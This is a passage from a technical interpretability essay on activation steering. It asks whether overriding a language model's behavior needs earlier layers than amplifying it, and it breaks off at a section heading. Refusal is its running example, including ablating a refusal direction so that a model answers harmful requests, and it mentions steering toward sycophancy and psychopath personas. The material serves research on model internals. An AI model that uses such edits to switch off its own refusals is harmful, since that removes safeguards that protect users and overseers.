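# Why amplifying an existing behavior and overriding it may need different intervention sites in a language model

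## What amplifying and overriding mean, and where one can intervene

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes internally as it runs, leaving the trained weights and the prompt unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the older methods of fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Researchers use steering to control a model, for instance to make it refuse a request or stop it from refusing, and to find out which parts of the network produce a behavior.

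An edit amplifies a behavior if it strengthens what the model already tended to do on a given input, and overrides it if it pushes against that tendency hard enough to change the outcome. Researchers often use the same place in the network for both. That may be a mistake, because overriding may need an earlier edit than amplifying does.

### From text to logits

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position, and each position has its own vector of numbers, often several thousand long. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. It begins as a stored embedding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*,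 write the work of layer $l$ at position $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term uses information from position $i$ and all earlier positions, and within a single run, only attention moves information between positions. It is a sum over several attention heads, each with its own pattern of which positions it uses. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) takes input only from its own position. The equations omit some details, such as a normalization step that rescales the vector before each component uses it.

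After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Since every component adds to the residual stream and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from the heads, the MLPs and the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full decomposition. But a late component's contribution depends nonlinearly on what earlier components wrote to the stream. An early edit therefore affects the output both directly, through what it leaves in the stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers add.

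For a choice between two outputs, the useful quantity is the margin: the logit of the output the model prefers minus the logit of its rival. The choice flips when the margin crosses zero. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, express it as a single inner product,

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \langle h(x),\, e_{y^+} - e_{y^-} \rangle,$$

where $h(x)$ is the final hidden state and the $e$'s are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens. For whole responses the identity is exact only at the position where two candidate responses part ways, say where one starts with "I cannot" and the other with "Sure".

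### Adding, ablating and patching

The simplest edit adds a vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes it with both of the indices that matter here, layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is a number that the experimenter chooses, positive or negative. To get $v$, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. In the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026),

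$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i,$$

where the $b$'s are activations on prompts that show the behavior to elicit and the $a$'s are activations on prompts that show the behavior to suppress. Matched pairs, such as the same question with two different answers attached, are preferable to unrelated examples, since fewer other differences leak into the vector.

The length of a difference-of-means vector is the distance between the two averages. If the experimenter leaves the vector unnormalized, as *Steering Awareness* (2025) does, then $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by exactly this distance. Below, "dose" means the signed size of an edit, measured in multiples of this distance. Coefficients from different papers cannot be compared directly. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescales its vector to length one, so its $\alpha$ is not in these units.

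Directional ablation removes instead of adding. With $\hat{r}$ a vector of length one, Arditi and colleagues compute

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

which deletes whatever part of the activation lies along $\hat{r}$ and leaves the rest. There is no coefficient to set, and the size of the edit depends on the input: where the activation has little along $\hat{r}$, ablation does little. Researchers also use "ablation" for knocking out a whole component, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset.

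Activation patching takes the replacement from a different run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one, and looks at how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". For a component $c$, an input $x$ and a source input $\tilde{x}$, Ferrando and colleagues' notation gives

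$$f\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^{c}(x) = f^{c}(\tilde{x}))\big),$$

that is, the model's output on $x$ with $c$ forced to the value it had on $\tilde{x}$. Patching needs no assumption that the behavior lies along one direction. It does carry over everything else that differs between the two prompts at that site.

### Amplifying and overriding are relative to the input

Whether adding or subtracting a vector amplifies a behavior or overrides it depends on the input, because the same vector can agree with the model on one input and oppose it on another. The baseline is what the model does on a given input with no edit. Let $m > 0$ be the model's margin in favor of that behavior, and let $\Delta$ be the change in margin caused by the edit. The edit amplifies the behavior if $\Delta > 0$ and overrides it if $\Delta < -m$. If $\Delta$ is between $-m$ and 0, the edit weakens the model's preference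 without changing its choice, which counts as a failed override at most.

For example, let $v$ be a refusal vector, the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. (Using a single vector is a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several refusal directions for different categories of request.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin for refusing over answering is +4 on a request for malware and −3 on a request for yoga advice, and that adding $v$ raises this margin by 5 on both.

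| | Malware request: model would refuse (+4) | Yoga request: model would answer (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the refusal vector (+5) | +9, amplifies refusing | +2, overrides answering |
| Subtract the refusal vector (−5) | −1, overrides refusing | −8, amplifies answering |

The vector's sign determines which behavior it promotes, and the input determines whether that amplifies or overrides what the model would otherwise do. The same is true of character traits. Adding a persona vector, a similar direction for a trait such as sycophancy, counts as amplification only where the model was already inclined to flatter. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) links even the direction of a vector's effect to which answer the model favored beforehand.

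Much of the best-known work on refusal covers only two of the four cells, both of them overrides. Arditi and colleagues add the vector on harmless requests and ablate the direction on harmful ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, patch states from an answering run into a refusing run and the reverse, so each patch works against what the receiving run would have done. Such experiments can show whether moving towards refusal is harder than moving away from it, which is easily confused with whether overriding is harder than amplifying. They provide much less evidence on the second question.

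Amplifying a behavior is also not necessarily gentler than overriding it. Adding the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations, with a coefficient of one, moves a typical harmless activation to about where harmful ones lie, a region the model reaches in ordinary use. Adding the same vector to the activation for a harmful request moves it beyond that region by the full distance between the two means. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites theoretical work that similarly finds such vectors well suited to moving negative examples to the positive side and poorly suited to examples already there.

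*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses "amplification" to mean multiplying the part of an activation that already lies along a direction, which cannot induce a feature that is absent. Amplifying in the baseline-relative sense is instead defined by its outcome, which addition, ablation or patching can all achieve.

### Depth, time and breadth

"Earlier" has two meanings in a transformer, and researchers choose a site along a further dimension that has nothing to do with order.

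An intervention's depth is the layer where it is applied. *From Behavior to Mechanism* steers at layer 40, in the middle of its model, so that the edit can affect the half of the network that follows. *Steering Awareness* injects its vectors about two thirds of the way through the network. Within a layer, one can edit the residual stream itself, the output of an MLP or a single attention head.

Time is the choice of token position. An experimenter can edit the prompt, the last token before the response begins, or the response as the model writes it. The effect of this choice depends on depth, because an edit at one position reaches later positions only through attention in the layers above it. Editing an early prompt token near the top of the network therefore has almost no effect on the response. An edit during the response can also affect later text by changing the token the model picks,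 since that token becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

Breadth is how many layers or positions the edit covers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds its vectors at three layers and every position, and again at each step of generation. Arditi and colleagues' two interventions differ in breadth. They add the vector at one layer, across all positions, but ablate the direction at all layers and positions. A comparison of the two therefore varies the operation, the target behavior and the breadth at once.

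Editing more positions also tends to make the intervention stronger overall, since an edit at ten positions applies the change ten times. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compensates for this by using smaller maximum coefficients for broader edits. On a Gemma model, the largest coefficient is 50 when only the last prompt token receives the vector, 5 when every prompt token does, and 3 when the edit covers both prompt and response.

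### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that overriding a behavior needs earlier sites than amplifying it does, where "earlier" mainly means at a lower layer. In a model with 40 layers, an edit at layer 10 changes the input to the 30 layers above it, and their outputs may then reinforce the new behavior. By layer 38, the residual stream already contains the contributions of nearly the whole network, which on balance favor the baseline behavior, and only two layers remain that could respond to the edit. An amplifying edit at layer 38 adds to those contributions, whereas an overriding edit has to outweigh them.

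The argument is plausible, but layers that can build on an early edit can also undo it. When an experimenter disturbs one component, later ones sometimes change their output and partly restore the original behavior, which researchers call self-repair. An early override passes through more layers that might do this. I would test whether the extra layers help or hurt rather than trust intuition. The hypothesis predicts that, with dose and positions held fixed, the last layer where overriding works should be earlier than the last layer where amplifying works.

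One rival explanation is that overriding needs edits at more positions, regardless of layer. If either of two positions is enough to trigger a refusal, editing one can install a refusal, but removing one means editing both. If a refusal requires both positions together, installing it could take two edits and removing it only one. Heimersheim and Nanda use such OR and AND arrangements to explain why patching in one direction is not equivalent to patching in the other. Liu and colleagues take symmetry as their null hypothesis, reasoning that if refusal works like a local switch, turning it on and turning it off should take equally local edits. If the rival explanation is right, applying a failed override at more positions should make it work without moving it to an earlier layer.

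Dose, the strength of the intervention, is a simpler possible explanation. An override has to shift the model by more than the baseline margin, while any positive shift counts as amplifying. In the yoga example, half the dose would move the margin from −3 to −0.5, and the model would still answer. A late override that fails may therefore just be too weak. Equal coefficients also don't guarantee equal shifts. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) rescales each vector separately because the same setting can move one trait about twice as far as another. To rule out dose, an experimenter has to test a range of strengths at every layer, in both directions.

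The difference could also come from the measurement. If a model already refuses 98% of harmful requests, an edit that amplifies refusal can raise the refusal rate by at most two points, however large its effect on the margin. Liu and colleagues guard against this saturation by reporting continuous margins alongside the discrete choice. A related problem arises when an edit comes after the model has settled its choice. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes the last layers as often barely updating the residual stream, with the prediction already fixed in earlier layers. After that point, changing the evidence for a decision no longer changes the decision. An edit to the evidence that favors the baseline choice will still seem to succeed, because the output already agrees with it, while an edit against that choice will visibly fail. By contrast, patching a whole late state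 will look effective regardless of where the model made the decision, because the patch copies in a finished decision.

The usual way of choosing a layer can hide whether a steering vector raises a behavior, lowers it, or does both. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first selects candidate layers by the gap between the behavior score at a coefficient of +1 and the score at −1. Suppose the baseline score is 0.5. A layer with scores of 0.9 at +1 and 0.5 at −1 then ranks the same as one with 0.5 at +1 and 0.1 at −1, even though the vector only raises the score at the first layer and only lowers it at the second.

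## What simple arithmetic predicts about early and late interventions

If later layers only counteract an edit, overriding a behavior takes a stronger edit than amplifying it, but doesn't require a particular layer. If later layers write the same information again, the choice of layer matters, and the best layer depends on what the experimenter edits. Two toy calculations show why.

### A larger dose but no preferred layer

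Suppose that a model's margin for its usual answer is

$$m(d) = 1 + 4d - 2d,$$

where $d$ is the dose at which an experimenter holds one important component. The component itself contributes $4d$. The $-2d$ comes from a counterweight, a later component that opposes it even when nobody intervenes, and the remaining 1 is evidence that the edit does not touch. At $d = 1$ the component has its normal value. At $d = -1$ it has the value from a matched input with the opposite answer, and at $d = 0$ it sits halfway between and favors neither. This scale comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, who measured counterweights that respond almost linearly between $-1$ and $1$. (Going from $1$ to $-1$ covers one full natural difference between the two inputs, so a change of 2 in $d$ corresponds to a steering dose of one.)

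The normal margin is 3. Deleting the component's signal, which means setting $d$ to 0, removes both its 4 points and the counterweight's −2, so the margin only falls to 1 and the answer stays the same. The counterweight's response to the component never changed, even though the result looks as if the model has repaired itself. To flip the answer, the experimenter needs $1 + 2d < 0$, or $d < -0.5$. This means the component has to support the other answer, at more than half the strength it would have on the opposite input.

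The counterweight dampens amplification as much as it dampens suppression. Raising $d$ from 1 to 2 adds 2 points instead of 4, and lowering $d$ by one unit subtracts 2 instead of 4.

The same reasoning covers any number of later layers, as long as they respond linearly. An edit of size $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ then changes the margin by

$$\Delta = g_\ell\,\delta,$$

where the gain $g_\ell$ includes everything the later layers do in response. With a positive gain, any positive $\delta$ amplifies, while overriding needs $\delta < -m/g_\ell$. The layer with the largest gain is the best one for both. Linear self-repair therefore predicts no difference in site, only a larger dose for overriding.

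An experiment with a fixed dose can make an override seem to need a particular layer when a larger dose would also work at other layers. Suppose the margin is 3 and the gains at layers 10, 20 and 30 are 4, 2 and 1. A dose of +1 amplifies the behavior at all three layers, and a dose of −4 flips the answer at all three, but a dose of −1 flips it only at layer 10. An experiment limited to doses of +1 and −1 would therefore suggest that overrides have to come early. If the gains increased with depth instead, the same experiment would suggest that overrides have to come late.

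Experimenters can't raise the steering coefficient indefinitely. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that steering worsens its predictions of ordinary text, and that for small coefficients the damage grows with the square of the coefficient. Tripling a small coefficient therefore does nine times the damage. If only so much damage is acceptable, layers with a low gain become unusable for overriding while remaining usable for amplifying. This limit can therefore make the usable sites for the two interventions differ even in a linear network. Whether it favors early or late layers depends on how the gain changes with depth.

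*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compares each layer's Jacobians, the matrices that describe how its output responds to small changes in its input. A layer is linear if its Jacobian is the same for every input. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between the dominant parts of Jacobians from unrelated inputs reached about 0.8 out of 1 in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, where even prompts about the same concept gave a similarity of only around 0.5. The assumption of equal damping is therefore less reliable in the middle layers, where researchers often steer. In the paper's analysis, the linearization error can also grow with the square of the distance from ordinary activations, so the assumption should fail for large overrides before it fails for small amplifications.

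The approximation is still good enough to be useful. Skifstad and colleagues used it to build a controller that cut Llama-3-8B's share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12%. But the controller acts at every layer and adjusts to the activations it encounters, so this result is weak evidence about which layer matters.

### When later layers write the same thing again

Now suppose three successive layers each read a cue, such as a word in the prompt, and each add +1 along the same direction in the residual stream. Separate evidence, which the model stores elsewhere, contributes −0.5, so the margin is 2.5. The table gives the margin after five different edits, each at four sites. An edit to the cue persists through all later layers.

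| Edit | Before layer 1 | Between layers 1 and 2 | Between layers 2 and 3 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 along the direction | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Set the direction to zero | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reverse the cue (+1 to −1) | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Strengthen the cue equally (+1 to +3) | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Subtract 3 along the direction | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

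Adding 1 amplifies the behavior equally at every site. Zeroing the direction overrides it only after layer 3, because the remaining layers write the information back after any earlier deletion. Reversing the cue overrides it only in the first two columns, before most of the layers have read it. The right site for an override therefore depends on whether it edits the evidence or deletes what the layers have written.

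The first two rows use different operations, so comparing them alone does not show that overriding depends on the site while amplifying does not. Subtraction depends on the site no more than addition does, if the experimenter subtracts enough.

The two cue edits are a fairer comparison, since they have the same size and opposite signs. Strengthening the cue works at three sites and reversing it works at only two, as the hypothesis predicts. But the threshold explains this difference too. Between layers 2 and 3, only one layer is left to read the cue, so the gain is low, and setting the cue to −2 instead of −1 would bring the margin down to −0.5. After layer 3, the model has committed and no change to the cue has any effect, so a comparison at that depth can mislead. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports an asymmetry score that changed from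 +0.82 to −0.28 when it was measured before the model had committed.

But a larger dose isn't always available, because activation patching can only copy in values that the model produces on some real input. If no input gives a cue of −2, patching the cue between layers 2 and 3 cannot flip the answer. If some input does give a stronger positive cue, patching there can still strengthen the answer, so the last site that works for overriding is earlier than the last site that works for amplifying.

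Several experiments suggest that networks restore deleted or altered information, although the clearest ones are not on ordinary language models. In a vision transformer, *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swaps the direction that represents how far away things are in an image. One layer later, 12% of the effect remained after a swap at layer 1, compared with 76% after a swap at layer 8. Early edits faded faster, as they would if later layers recomputed distance from the rest of the activation. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an even faster recovery from erasing a direction that encodes spatial extent. After a single attention step, a linear probe could read spatial extent almost as well as without the erasure ($R^2$ of 0.909 against 0.912). The model might have rewritten the erased direction, but the probe would give the same result if the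 model had formed a different representation of the same quantity.

Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, come closest to the toy example. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two of them in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and rebuilds concepts such as an unstated country on each pass, so an ablation has to cover every remaining pass to work. Huginn-0125 runs a four-layer core 16 times in their experiments, with the encoded input fed back in each time. Ablating Huginn only within the last window of about two passes worked exactly as well as ablating throughout, much like zeroing the direction after layer 3 in the toy example.

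Huginn responds differently from the toy example when the cue changes. Partway through the run, Wang and Reid replaced the encoded input with one from a prompt that differed in a single word. The model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those where the swap began as late as pass 12. A late reversal fails in the toy example because the earlier +1s are still in the sum, but in Huginn the old content fades within about two passes, so the remaining passes can replace it. A reversal has to come early only if what the layers have already written persists. Ordinary transformers do add to a shared stream, but later layers can also cancel what is there. Their layers also have different weights, so there is less reason to expect each one to repeat the work of the last.

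A late change to the cue can also fail because the information has moved. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) studies image classifiers by replacing the activations at a visual cue's location, at each layer, with those from a matched image that lacks the cue. If the replacement no longer undoes the cue's effect on the decision, the original location is no longer sufficient to control that effect. The study reports that the classifiers keep using cues after such removal. The equivalent in a language model would be a prompt word whose content attention has already copied to other positions. An experimenter could then edit an earlier layer or edit every position that holds a copy, so a failed late override doesn't by itself show whether the edit needs to come earlier or cover more positions.

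### More layers to build on an edit, and more to undo it

The layers after an edit can strengthen or weaken its effect, and even small changes compound. Suppose each later layer increases the edit's effect on the margin by 5%. With 30 layers still to come, the effect ends up 4.3 times as large, and with two layers to come, 1.1 times. If each layer shrinks the effect by 5% instead, the early edit keeps 21% of its strength and the late one keeps 90%. For both amplifying and overriding, the early edit is therefore better only if later layers strengthen its effect.

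Amplifying and overriding will have different best sites only if layers treat supporting edits differently from opposing ones, which could plausibly happen in two ways. Layers might shrink an edit only when it contradicts the rest of the residual stream. The best site for overriding would then be later than the best site for amplifying, contrary to the hypothesis. Alternatively, a strong enough override might cause the following layers to compute the new answer and reinforce it, which would favor overriding early. Simple arithmetic cannot show which effect is more common, and results can vary even within a single model. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that a probe-derived direction faded within a few layers unless they added it at several layers in a row, while a difference-of-means vector worked when added at one layer.

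Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a useful way to write the two parts of an edit's effect. If an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream $h$ at some layer, the final logits are

$$y(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)W^\top,$$

where LN is the final normalization step and $W$ is the unembedding matrix. The residual stream carries $\alpha v$ straight to the output, and $R(\alpha)$ collects the rest, including how the later layers respond to the edit. After the last layer there is no such response. For an early edit, the response can be most of the effect, and it can help or hurt.

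Because each layer normalizes its input, $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. The carried vector eventually becomes so much larger than $R(\alpha)$ that the output no longer depends on the prompt. In this sense, a large enough $\alpha$ overcomes any self-repair from any layer. But the model then outputs whichever tokens the vector itself points to after unembedding, and these may have little to do with the intended behavior. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered very hard, the top tokens were more closely related to the target concept for vectors from middle and late layers than for early ones. Very strong steering therefore favors later sites. Early sites have an advantage only if the model's own layers do something useful with the edit, which requires an $\alpha$ small enough for them to keep working normally.

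### Steering as a shift in log-odds

For a choice between two answers, the margin equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering adds a constant to the log-odds whatever the prompt. They also include the effect of showing the model examples of a behavior in the prompt:

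$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}.$$

Here $c$ is the behavior, $c'$ is its absence, $m$ is the steering coefficient (above, it was the margin) and $N$ is the number of examples. The researchers fit the other constants to the model's answers. Among these, $b$ is the model's initial leaning and $a$ is how much each unit of steering shifts that leaning. In their Bayesian interpretation, steering changes the model's prior belief that the behavior is called for, and the examples are evidence.

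To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They varied the steering strength and gave it up to 128 examples of in-character answers. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average.

Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that the model mostly rejects at first, so steering towards one is initially an override. After enough examples the model adopts the persona by itself, and the same vector at the same layer now amplifies it. A single slope $a$ fits well across this change, which supports equal damping in both directions. This support is limited because they fit averages over many prompts and did not test whether separate slopes would fit better. The pattern also breaks down at large coefficients. They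 found that steering usually works at only one or a few layers, but did not examine whether these layers differ between amplifying and overriding.

Turning log-odds back into probabilities gives an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Near the flat ends, equal shifts in opposite directions can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer with 95% probability, which is a log-odds of about 2.9. A shift of +2 raises this to 99.3%, and a shift of −2 lowers it to 72%. The downward shift seems more than five times as effective if we measure the change in probability. But if we measure whether the model ends up favoring the intended answer, the amplification succeeds and the override fails, even though the two shifts are the same size.

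Comparing effects at a single dose is also unreliable when the dose curve shifts sideways between conditions, because the ratio of effects then depends on which dose the experimenter picked. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) allows for such a shift between steering a model in ordinary chat and steering it as an agent, so it estimates the dose at the midpoint of each curve instead. The equivalent for amplifying and overriding is to compare the slopes of the curves in log-odds.

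However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive much the same S-shaped curve from a simplified model in which no layers follow the edit, so the shape is not evidence about the site. They observed mostly S-shaped curves in real models, with exceptions where punctuation dominated under strong steering. Their theory also predicts that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. If an experimenter scores an override by one token, such as "Sure", the override could therefore fail because the steering was too strong.

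### Control with and against a model's leaning

A small study by Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, contrasts the two kinds of control directly. Jemley replaced the middle two layers of a six-layer transformer with a block in which depth is continuous. Within it, the hidden state $H$ follows a differential equation,

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = \alpha F_\theta(H, \tau, u),$$

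where $\tau$ is depth, $\alpha$ is a learned scale and $u$ is a control signal. Jemley then trained this block to complete "The movie was..." with "good" when $u = +1$ and with "bad" when $u = -1$.

With $u = 0$, the model gave "good" a probability of 91.4% and "bad" 3.3%. Positive control reached its target with 98% probability and negative control with 88%. The equation solver evaluated $F_\theta$ about 14 times for positive control and 20 times for negative control, which indicates that the path through the block curves more sharply in the negative case. Jemley calls positive control cooperative, because it matches the model's existing preference, and negative control adversarial.

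Adversarial (negative) control has a much larger effect than positive control in log-odds, although the accuracies make it look weaker. The log-odds of "good" over "bad" start at about +3.3. Positive control raises them by 2.9 to +6.2, and negative control lowers them by 9.4 to −6.1. The end points are almost symmetric around zero, as one might expect from a model trained to hit both targets, so the unequal shifts mostly reflect the starting point.

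This is weak evidence about ordinary language models. Training shaped the block so that $u$ would work in both directions, whereas an ordinary model was not trained to respond to a steering vector, and its later layers may well counteract one. The control signal also acts throughout the block, so the experiment does not compare an early site with a late one. The model has only about 30 million parameters, and Jemley used a single prompt, for which "good" was always the default. The extra solver steps could therefore come from opposing the default or from something particular to "bad". A prompt that made "bad" the more likely completion would distinguish these explanations.

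## How later layers compensate when a component is removed

Ablating a component often weakens a behavior by much less than the component contributed to it, because later layers compensate, an effect called self-repair. If they compensate only when something pushes the model away from its usual answer, overriding a behavior would be harder than amplifying it and might need a different site. If they instead act like the counterweight in the toy calculation, they should dampen amplification too.

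### Backup heads and copy suppression

Researchers first saw such compensation in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, on a task called indirect object identification. After "Anna and Paul went to the park, and Paul threw the ball to", the model should predict "Anna". A few attention heads, called name movers, attend to "Anna" from the last position and raise its logit. When Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more to the correct name's logit. The negative name movers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less.

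McDougall and colleagues (2023) explained the second change. One of the negative name movers performs copy suppression, which means it attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. It depends on the name movers' output to single out "Anna". *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) recounts that copy-suppression heads attend about equally to both names once the experimenter removes that output from their input.

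Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, even without ablation. The backup heads also moved names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, skipping the layers in between. In the original task, earlier heads have usually moved the name already.

Rushing and Nanda connect this compensation to the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by reducing its remaining error. Later layers would then correct the error left by an ablation in the same way they correct other errors. The hypothesis can't fully explain the compensation, because later layers don't seem to compensate for some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token.

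### The hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how each layer affects the logit of the model's top answer.

The experimenters measured a layer's effect in two ways. Its direct effect is what its output adds to the logit when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, with everything else fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. They used resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect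 it to be at least as large because the ablation might also break later layers that depend on the missing output.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated the attention layer at depth 18 in their example prompts, the attention layer at depth 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Several late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

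Across all prompts, the combined compensation was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect. When layer 23 was ablated, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed more after earlier layers were ablated, but after layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the logit less.

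Early layers had almost no direct effect on the right answer's logit, so later layers had almost nothing to restore, yet ablating early layers still lowered that logit a lot. An early ablation can therefore do damage even when many layers follow it. But lowering the right answer's logit doesn't necessarily make the model switch to a particular other answer, which an override usually has to do.

McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple mechanisms that would hide an ablation. Suppose an output is

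$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $u$ is the input and $x$ normally equals $u$. With erasure, $f = -x$, so the later component always cancels the earlier one. With self-repair in their stricter sense, $f$ is 0 while $x$ has its normal value and becomes $u$ once anything disturbs $x$. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases. Doubling $x$ separates them, because erasure cancels the extra signal, whereas the second rule taken literally gives $y = 3u$ and makes the amplification stronger. An ablation alone cannot tell an experimenter which of these behaviors to expect when amplifying.

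The model in this experiment compensates for removed components even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it seemed a natural explanation for why models can compensate. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way.

### Why repair is partial and noisy

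Whole layers are large targets, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single attention heads in several models, including the Pythia and GPT-2 families and Llama-7B, on text like that used in pretraining. They used a million tokens for most of these models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

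where the first term is the change in the correct token's logit and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

On the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. For some heads, the direct effect was almost useless for predicting the effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair, and they identified two that contribute.

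One is the normalization step before the unembedding, LayerNorm in most of these models. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. If ablation changes this factor to $S'$ and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The final LayerNorm then divides by a smaller scaling factor, which scales up the remaining contributions to the logits. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Even if the original factor is only 1.02 times the new one, a 10-logit gap between two tokens grows by 0.2.

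On average, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. The figure is rough. Rushing and Nanda calculated it on the same top 2% of tokens and capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, because otherwise a few extreme values dominated the average. They note that the 30% average could partly reflect rescaling exceeding the head's direct effect in 30% of cases.

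However much of the repair comes from the final normalization, it cannot stop an override by itself. It multiplies both answers' logits by the same positive number, so it can widen the gap between them but, apart from any fixed bias term, can't change which is higher.

The other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, does change the relative logits. Like the counterweight in the toy calculation, some later neurons cancel part of what a head writes, and they cancel less once the head is gone. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

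Which neurons matter depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions, and much of the change canceled out. An experimenter who wanted to disable the opposition before an override therefore couldn't simply switch off a fixed handful of neurons.

### Released opposition or new support

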